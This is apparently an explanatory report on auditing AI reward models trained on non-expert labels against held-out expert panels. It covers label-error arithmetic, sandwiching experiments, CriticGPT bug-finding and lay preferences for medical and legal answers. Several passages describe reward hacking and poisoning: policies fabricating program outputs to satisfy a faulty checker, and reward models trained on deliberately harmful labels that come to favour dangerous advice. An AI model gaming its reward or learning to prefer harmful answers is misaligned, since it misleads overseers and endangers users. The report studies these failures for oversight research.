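# Auditing reward models trained on non-expert labels against held-out domain experts

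## What does it mean to audit a reward model against experts?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human judgments so that the answers people prefer score higher, then use the scores to train another model, the policy, or to select among its outputs. Most of these judgments are crowd labels, which are choices made by paid raters with no professional background in the subject, such as medicine, law or programming. An expert audit compares the reward model's scores with the judgments of an expert panel, a group of qualified practitioners whose labels were not used to build the reward model. The comparison matters most on questions where an untrained reader cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because crowd labels on those questions may have trained the reward model to score answers wrongly.

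### From a rater's choice to a score

The training data consists of comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). To save time, it showed contractors between four and nine answers at once and asked them to rank them all, which gives 36 pairs when there are nine answers.

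Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

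P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing until there is another score to compare it with.

To build the model itself, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number, and run both answers of each pair through it. The loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

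loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 when the rater's chosen answer scores two points above the other and 2.13 when it scores two points below, so training adjusts the model most on pairs where it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. The formula uses only the two scores and the rater's choice, so the truth of an answer affects the loss only through its effect on that choice.

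A trained reward model can be used for best-of-n selection, where the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. It can also be used for reinforcement learning, where it scores the policy's answers and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy drifted from the starting model, to limit over-optimization of the score.

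A model that outputs one number in this way is a scalar reward model. Generative reward models instead score answers through text generation. Those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique of an answer and then derive a score from it, while the one in *GRAM* (2025) reads two answers together and uses the probability of the label "A" as the reward. An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer has simply prompted to grade or compare answers. A rubric grader checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria and adds up the weights of those it meets. In the evaluations of *Health-SCORE* (2026), for instance, physicians wrote the criteria and a language model only checked whether a response met them.

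An audit can treat all of these alike, since each ultimately ranks one answer above another. But the crowd's labels influence some more than others. A scalar model's standard of quality comes from the labels and its base model's earlier training, while a rubric grader's depends more on whoever wrote the rubric.

### What accuracy on crowd labels measures

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer preferred in the reference labels. Random guessing scores 50%. Some tests are harder, such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which requires the model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In ordinary development, the reference labels are crowd labels that the developer set aside before training.

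Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy. The drop was small, so the researchers concluded that the models had not merely learned the habits of particular people. That seems right, but all five groups came from the same team. If the whole team shared a blind spot, a reward model would have scored well by reproducing it. The researchers also generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible, but it left technical answers thinly covered in both the training and test data.

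A reward model's agreement with the crowd only loosely constrains its agreement with experts. Suppose the model matches the crowd on 70% of pairs, and the crowd matches the experts on 75%. Because each pair has only two possible answers, the model agrees with the experts when it matches the crowd on a pair the crowd got right, or differs on one the crowd got wrong. Its agreement with the experts could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how often it differs from the crowd on the pairs the crowd got wrong. If those differences are independent of the crowd's mistakes, the figure is 60%.

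The upper part of that range is plausible. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models in many cases already outperform non-expert raters, and only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. A model that learns from many thousands of choices can average out raters' random errors, but not a mistake that most raters make, such as taking a fluent answer for a correct one. An audit could therefore turn out well or badly, and the crowd score alone does not predict which.

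### Sandwiching

The idea of keeping experts out of training and using them only to check the result goes back to Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses GPT-3 as its example. GPT-3 had learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who understand less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. The proposed experiment was to "sandwich" the model between a less capable group of people and a more capable one, then look for methods that would let the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

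In reply to a commenter who feared systems that merely look good to their supervisors, Cotra agreed that the experts should be "completely and totally absent from the training process". This was because Cotra wanted methods that would still work once no human expert was better than the model, and a method that relies on expert data during training gives no evidence that it would.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out the proposal as an experiment, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice exams, up to professional level. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. These take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a five-minute limit made ordinary readers non-experts. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions alone and a separate 100 while chatting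 with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 samples | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable assistant scored higher than they did alone, and about ten points higher than the assistant's best solo result. That result came from best-of-n selection, with a reward model picking among 20 samples of the assistant's reasoning. There are reasons to discount the gain somewhat. The researchers dropped one participant per task, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided and hardly counted as non-experts. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody can do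 when supervising a model on questions with no known answer. The help made participants overconfident, and on the MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its 99% maximum, the group was right 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that they simplified the protocol by using the benchmarks' answer keys in place of experts. More recent work makes similar substitutions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied the sandwich protocol to lay people who want a website built. In its large-scale runs, one language model played the lay user and another checked the finished specification against a known list of requirements.

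An expert audit of a reward model uses the same arrangement to test something else. Bowman and colleagues measured how well non-experts do with an AI's help. In an audit, raters make their choices, usually without help, training turns those choices into a scoring function, the reward model, and experts check that function. The experts have to be actual people this time, because open-ended medical or legal advice has no answer key.

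In the full version of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues would compare the non-experts' model with one trained under careful expert supervision. Reward model audits tend to omit this comparison, which would require an otherwise identical reward model trained on a separate set of expert labels. Without it, a low score could be due to either faulty crowd labels or a model too weak to learn the subject from anyone.

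### What "held-out" forbids

In an audit, Cotra's condition means that the expert labels must be held out, with no influence on the reward model before the test. No pair from the audit may contribute to the training loss, whoever labeled it. Nor may the expert labels be used to tune the learning rate, the weights in a rubric or the wording of an LLM judge's prompt. Even a few of the panel's verdicts may not be included in that prompt as examples. Bowman and colleagues gave their assistant five solved questions in one experimental condition and warned that the expert answers probably made the result artificially strong.

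Developers are most likely to compromise a held-out set without noticing when they use it to choose between models. Suppose ten saved versions of a reward model all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each one on the same 200 expert-labeled pairs and reports the best score. If the ten make unrelated errors, that score will be about five points too high on average, through luck alone. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same pairs, so the real inflation would be smaller, but selection would still bias the reported accuracy upward.

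Separate labels are not enough if the test prompts have leaked into the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased human conversations and checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. The expert and crowd labels can also be linked through the people involved. If doctors on the expert panel wrote the guidelines that the crowd followed, some of the agreement between the two groups comes from those guidelines.

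Finally, once developers have read the model's failures on an audit set and retrained the model to remove them, the old pairs mainly show whether the retraining worked. A claim about the model's performance across the whole field then requires new pairs.

### One pair through the whole audit

An auditor might want to know whether a reward model can judge advice about everyday medicines, a domain kept deliberately narrow so that any family doctor can judge every item in it. A good general score would not answer this question. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open scalar reward models, includes versions built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The Llama version leads by 84.1% to 78.4% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the Qwen version ahead on Chinese legal answers, by 78.1% to 70.9%. Part of the reversal may be due to language rather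 than law, but a buyer who relied on the general ranking would have picked the worse model for judging Chinese legal answers.

The auditor next collects real questions and has the policy answer each one twice. One patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether a week of ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Answer A is warm and well organized. It says a short course is fine as long as the patient takes it with food and keeps to the dose on the packet. Answer B is shorter and a little brusque. It says not to take ibuprofen, because combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding and food does not remove that risk. It suggests paracetamol instead, and a call to the clinic, since regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect.

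The way an auditor filters such pairs substantially affects the measured accuracy. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if an automatic score separated the two answers by at least 10% and a human annotator then confirmed the automatic preference. This left 1,331 comparisons but removed the contested ones, so accuracy on this set reflects performance on fairly clear cases. An auditor of medical advice keeps the unclear cases too, to learn how the reward model handles them.

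Three physicians now read the warfarin pair independently. The order of the answers is random, and the physicians know neither which model wrote them nor how the reward model scored them nor what any crowd rater chose. The protocol in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) was similar: three board-certified physicians practiced on 20 examples and then scored outputs for 200 questions, spread across topics and levels of difficulty, without knowing which model they were reading. (The same three had earlier annotated the reference claims for that test set, so their scores are not a second opinion on the reference.)

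The auditor also has to decide what to ask the experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians judged answers from 13 language models across 76 medical specialties, both by choosing the better of two and by scoring answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Their choices were a poor guide to safety. The auditor therefore asks the three physicians which answer a patient could more safely follow, rather than which is better overall, and all three pick B. Experts on a panel often disagree, which limits how high any reward model can score against them.

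The reward model scores A at 1.9 and B at 0.7, a difference of 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability that a rater would prefer A. Pairwise accuracy counts this as a miss regardless of the size of the difference. A generative model that reads both answers together can favor whichever comes first. If the judge had been such a model, the auditor would have run the pair in both orders and averaged the results, as Huang and colleagues did.

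Suppose an audit covers 400 pairs, the physicians call 100 of them ties, and the reward model agrees with the panel on 225 of the other 300. Its pairwise accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of about five points. That many ties is realistic, since experts in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs. If the auditor had forced a choice and the physicians had guessed on the 100 ties, the same reward model's expected accuracy would have been about 69%. The accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how many ties there were and how they were handled.

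That leaves 75 pairs on which the reward model and the panel disagree. The auditor reads each one, ideally with fresh crowd labels for the same pairs. If crowd raters also choose A in the warfarin case, the reward model has probably reproduced their mistake. If they choose B, the fault is in the model or its training. The auditor can also edit the responses and score them again. If B wins after the auditor rewrites it in A's friendly tone without changing the advice, tone was deciding the comparison. If A's score hardly changes when the auditor changes only its verdict on ibuprofen, the reward model is not responding to the drug interaction.

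The auditor also sorts the misses by how much harm they could do. Pairwise accuracy gives the warfarin pair the same weight as a pair in which both answers are safe and one explains the dose more clearly. But a reward model whose 75 misses were all harmless would be much better for training a medical assistant.

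## What errors do raters miss, and what does the reward model learn from them?

Raters overlook many errors, even in subjects they know. The clearest evidence comes from code, where researchers can plant a bug and see who finds it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to critique code by quoting lines from an answer and commenting on what is wrong with them. They hoped these critiques would help the people whose judgments train ChatGPT.

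### The CriticGPT study

The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, so they were better qualified than ordinary crowd raters, though they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

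The study used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, a function that was supposed to create several separate lists instead created several references to a single list, so changing one changed them all. The contractors also had to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier rater had noticed. These detected bugs are more natural but also easier to find, since a rater had already caught each one.

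Contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They had the description of the bug, so they could tell whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to review code. The study plots these catch rates but doesn't give exact figures. The researchers thought the humans caught fewer bugs mainly because people working alone wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They ranked gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. CriticGPT had an advantage, since most of its training data also consisted of code with inserted bugs.

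The researchers also had contractors work from CriticGPT's critiques. Contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. These teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. People working alone reported the fewest nonexistent bugs, but their critiques were much less complete.

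On the detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time. They preferred critiques from people working with CriticGPT to those of unaided people 60% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the second figure as people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is how often a second contractor preferred the assisted critique, but it is easy to mistake for the share of bugs caught.

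### Errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with programming. When a critique pointed to a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time.

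Reviewers confirmed problems in 24% of the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT had flagged. This is commonly misread as 24% of all the "flawless" data. If CriticGPT had flagged 300 answers out of 1,000, for instance, the reviewers would have confirmed problems in 72, or about 7% of the total. The study does not give the share that CriticGPT actually flagged.

The contrast between 24% and 6% is also hard to interpret. The flagged answers probably contained more errors than the average "flawless" answer, because CriticGPT had picked them out. The reviewers had also just read a complaint about the answer. Some will have recognized a real mistake they would otherwise have missed, while others may have accepted a complaint that was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that its critics invent problems and that these sometimes mislead trainers into labeling answers wrongly. To separate these effects, the researchers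 would have needed another group to review the same flagged answers without the critiques. Even so, reviewers confirmed hundreds of errors that the first rater had missed, and the 6% figure suggests that a second unaided rater would have caught fewer of them.

Reward model labels come from choosing the better of two answers, which is a different task from finding a bug. McAleese and colleagues tested this kind of choice on hard problems from programming competitions. They paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. Contractors did worse as the problems got harder, and critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find one that passed, but gave contractors only one critique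 of each. The critic was an early GPT-4-sized model, and they thought a sufficiently capable one might help.

The negative result matters because the rest of the study assumes that people who catch more bugs will produce better labels, and that better labels will produce a better model. The researchers did not test these assumptions by training a policy on critic-assisted labels. They also warned that critics might remove some human biases while introducing consistent new ones. Consistent biases are a particular problem for a reward model, as the arithmetic of label errors shows.

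### Random errors and systematic errors

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured how often raters miss factual errors when choosing between two answers. They used GPT-4o mini to write two long answers to each of 100 prompts, then put one to three false details, such as a wrong name or date, into one of them. Three non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without the planted errors in 77% of the rest. If they always chose correctly when they found an error and guessed when they missed it, they found the error in about 54% of the pairs they decided. An LLM judge with a simple prompt agreed with the correct label on 63% of pairs, but reached 81% with a web-search tool for checking facts, so looking things up was enough to expose many of the errors.

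In this test, both answers came from the same model and had a similar style. A rater who missed the planted error had little else to judge by, so it is reasonable to assume the rater guessed. Errors from guessing are random, and a reward model can learn the correct ranking despite them.

To see why, suppose that answer A deserves a reward Δ points higher than answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful rater chooses A with probability σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. Now suppose that a slip reverses each choice with probability ε, whichever answer the rater would have chosen. The probability that the label favors A becomes

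(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

When the error rate ε is below one half, the better answer still wins most of the labels, but by a smaller margin. If answer A should score two points higher than answer B and 20% of choices are reversed, raters favor A 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the reward model learns a lead of about one point. Detecting a difference between two answers close in quality also takes more labels, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

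Experiments broadly agree. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80% on the benchmark RewardBench after researchers replaced a quarter of its training labels with random ones. The score was 76% with half of the labels random, 72% with three quarters, and 53% with all of them. About half of random labels are right by chance, so replacing three quarters of the labels corresponds to an ε of roughly 37.5%. Replacing all of them raises ε to 50%, at which point the formula predicts that the labels carry no information.

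Real answers usually differ in style, and a rater who cannot see an error may go by how well an answer reads. The misses then all lean the same way. Suppose that 60% of raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one. If the reward model scores the wrong answer d points higher, its average loss on these labels is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d))

The training loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, where d is the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's. This gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the model learns to score the wrong answer about 0.41 points higher.

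Collecting more crowd labels makes the mistake more certain. With 100 labels, the 60% preference for the wrong answer has a standard error of about five points, so the right answer could still come out ahead by chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and there is almost no chance of that happening. Majority voting raises the error rate further. If raters err independently, a majority vote of three raters picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 raters about 98% of the time.

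The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what the reward model will learn. Suppose raters err on 15% of labels across 1,000 pairs. If the error rate is the same on every pair, a model with enough labels could in principle order all 1,000 correctly. But the same average could come from 900 pairs with a 10% error rate and 100 pairs with a 60% error rate. A model that fitted those labels perfectly would get the 100 pairs wrong, and those might well be the pairs that require expertise.

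In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning. Small language models practiced decimal arithmetic while an automatic checker, standing in for a reward model, rewarded correct answers. When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell below 1% because the model learned to write programs and make up their results.

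Automatic checkers make simpler errors than human raters, but the pattern seems to hold fairly widely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Random errors can still do harm. In one of those studies, a Qwen model lost only about four points on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

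### How many labels are wrong?

Estimates of label error in real preference data vary widely, even for a single dataset such as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between AI answers. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to check 2,000 HH-RLHF pairs, and it disagreed with the human choice in only 18, or 0.9%. But the prompt included the rater's choice, which may have influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgment.

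Other methods give far higher figures. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model disagreed with 25% of the HH-RLHF labels. Reversing those labels improved the language model trained on the data, which suggests that more of the disputed labels were wrong than right. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another set of human preferences, but under 4% of HelpSteer, which also has human labels.

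*Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that three people checked 50 examples from HH-RLHF by hand and found that more than 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. When both answers to a question are wrong, a rater can pick the better one and still pick an incorrect one, so this figure is not the rate at which raters chose badly.

None of these figures comes from domain experts judging both answers. Software such as Cleanlab has another weakness here, because it usually relies on a model trained on the labels it is checking. It can pick out a label that goes against the general pattern, but if most raters make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the general pattern and the software can't detect it this way.

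Asking raters the same question twice has a similar limitation, because a rater who falls for the same fluent mistake both times counts as consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of personalized answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If everyone has a stable preference and slips with probability ε each time, their two choices should match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement corresponds to an ε of 20%. This is a useful estimate of random error, at least for a matter of taste like this one.

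Raters' inconsistency is also partly systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how people rated AI prompts and answers in two datasets. They found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters had only added random noise, most of it should have canceled out in the averages. Because people's values differ on what is harmful, it is unclear whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

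Crowd labels by themselves generally cannot settle how often raters are wrong on a particular item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, make this precise for raters who approve or reject single answers. They write the probability that a rater approves an answer as

(1 − μ − ν)p + ν

where p is the probability that the answer deserves approval, μ is the rate at which raters reject good answers and ν is the rate at which they approve bad ones. Suppose that 60% of raters approve an answer. It could be a good answer whose merits 40% of them missed, with p = 1 and μ = 0.4. It could equally be a bad answer whose flaw 60% of them missed, with p = 0 and ν = 0.6. The labels look identical in both cases. To tell such cases apart, the researchers estimate μ and ν with the help of a small set of trusted labels, which they suggest developers could get from experts or from repeated annotation.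 For a mistake that most raters share, repeating the annotation with the same kind of rater would not help.

### From one field to others

A reward model learns which features of an answer raters tend to prefer and uses them to score answers it has never seen. For example, a model might score only correctness and fluency. If raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time when two answers are equally fluent, correctness is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. If they choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 60% of the time, fluency must be worth 0.41 points more than correctness, or about 1.8 in total. The model would then prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones in every field, including fields that never came up in its training.

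*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) showed how far a preference learned in one field can spread. Puri and Prakash started with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). Human annotators checked part of that data and had to use a search engine to verify facts. Puri and Prakash then trained the models further on only 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, in which the label always favored the harmful answer.

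The harmful answers were plausible. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly identify a probable febrile seizure. The harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the sound one says a medical professional needs to see the child that day.

The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, personal relationships and computer security. Before the extra training, both models preferred the sound answer every time. The Llama version preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields after training on medical advice, and in 97% after training on financial advice. The model trained on medical advice preferred the harmful answer in every pair about safety at home, but in only 55% of those about relationships.

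To check whether the harmful content was responsible, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the more polite one. This copy preferred the harmful answer in about 10% of the test pairs, possibly because the politer answers in its training data also tended to be less specific and the harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring.

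Further training also changed the models internally. A scalar reward model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers from which its final layer computes the score. In the original Llama version, the vectors for sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart. Every kind of further training, including the politeness training, brought them to within about 4 degrees of each other, which left only a small difference in score between sound and harmful answers. With harmful labels, a further rotation of about a degree was then enough to make harmful answers score higher than sound ones.

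A general benchmark barely revealed this problem. The harmful training lowered the Llama version's score on RewardBench 2 by only about five points, and it still outscored the unaltered Qwen version. Its score on the safety questions fell further, by 7 to 11 points, but remained at 85% or higher. An expert panel comparing sound and harmful advice in almost any of the eight fields would have seen the problem at once.

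Ordinary label errors may spread much less. Puri and Prakash reversed every label in a small dataset and trained on it last, whereas crowd raters' mistakes are mixed with many more sound judgments. The researchers did not test how the effect changes with the share of bad labels. Language models wrote all of the training and test pairs. On broader questions, such as what someone should do when bored, the altered Llama models preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs. The researchers also did not train a policy against the altered reward models, so it is still unknown whether it would have learned to give harmful advice.

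## When do lay readers prefer a wrong answer to a right one?

Puri and Prakash chose their harmful labels on purpose. Crowd raters would teach a reward model something similar only if they regularly preferred wrong answers to right ones. Showing that they do requires both lay people's judgments of the answers and a separate, reliable verdict on which answer is right. Few of the many studies that appear to show it have both. More often, researchers find that lay people prefer AI answers to professionals' answers, which is a mistake only if the AI answers are worse.

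### Medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how much lay people trust AI answers that physicians had already graded. They took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with yes, maybe and no as the options. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with 300 lay people, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 answers from the HealthTap doctors. In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

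| Lay rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The only statistically significant difference was in understanding.

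The low-accuracy group may have included sound answers, so the results don't establish that lay people trust wrong medical advice as much as a doctor's. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew that they were grading an AI. Six others graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know the source, rated the AI's answers significantly lower. A bias against AI could therefore have put sound answers in the low-accuracy group, though some of the original physicians may just have been stricter.

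The doctors' answers also varied in quality. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the tube that drains it. GPT-3 wrote that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Another doctor's advice on taping fingers was full of misspellings and hard to follow, so some readers had reason to find the doctors harder to understand.

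In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller comparison with newer models. They took 30 questions from AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, and collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Ten lay people and five physicians rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete, and the least likely to cause harm, but the lay raters gave all three models similarly high marks.

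Labels from raters like these would be more uninformative than misleading for a reward model, because choosing between two answers that both look good is close to guessing. The one sign of a real conflict was that lay raters found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. By contrast, lay raters trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate.

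Physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, so the gap between the two groups is hard to interpret. Lay people also had few gross errors to miss, since physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings.

### Therapists, lawyers and fact-checkers

In a mental health study, lay people and therapists mostly agreed on which answers were better. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, sampled 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and didn't tell the raters that AI was involved. The 150 lay users rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect, how well they answered the question, and overall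 appeal. So did 23 licensed therapists, who also found the AI answers more professionally acceptable.

The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were few of them. Only three of their 18 comparisons meet the strict threshold the researchers set to account for multiple tests. But all 18 favor the AI, so an audit using these therapists as its expert panel would probably have supported the crowd's preference. The audit would not have shown whether either group can spot dangerous advice, because the researchers had checked beforehand that none of the answers was harmful.

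Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, and collected answers from ChatGPT and from three lawyers who specialized in those areas. Fifty people who didn't know the source of the advice rated how confident they would feel acting on it, and gave ChatGPT 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group of 78 people gave ChatGPT 7.08 and the lawyers 6.82. Another 50 people knew who had written each answer, and their ratings of the two sources did not differ significantly.

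Schneiders and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the advice was correct, so the experiments show a preference but not whether it was mistaken. Some of the published answers suggest that it may sometimes have been. In one case, a man said his father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained the offense as causing an obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offense to breach an order in force on a particular road. A lay reader has no way of knowing that the two answers describe different offenses.

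The evidence from fact-checking has the same gap. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, showed 99 lay readers pairs of articles debunking the same false claim, one by a professional fact-checker and one by an AI. In about 62% of 495 comparisons, readers found the AI article clearer, more complete and more persuasive. The AI articles scored lower on automated measures of evidence use, but the researchers did not assess whether the articles were factually sound. Readers also had some reasonable complaints about the professionals' articles, describing some as rambling, angry or reliant on poor sources.

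### Agreement with the reader

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not, provides the best-known evidence that people reward wrong answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested both people and a reward model. For the test of people, GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, on 23 features such as truthfulness and friendliness. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also did better than untruthful ones.

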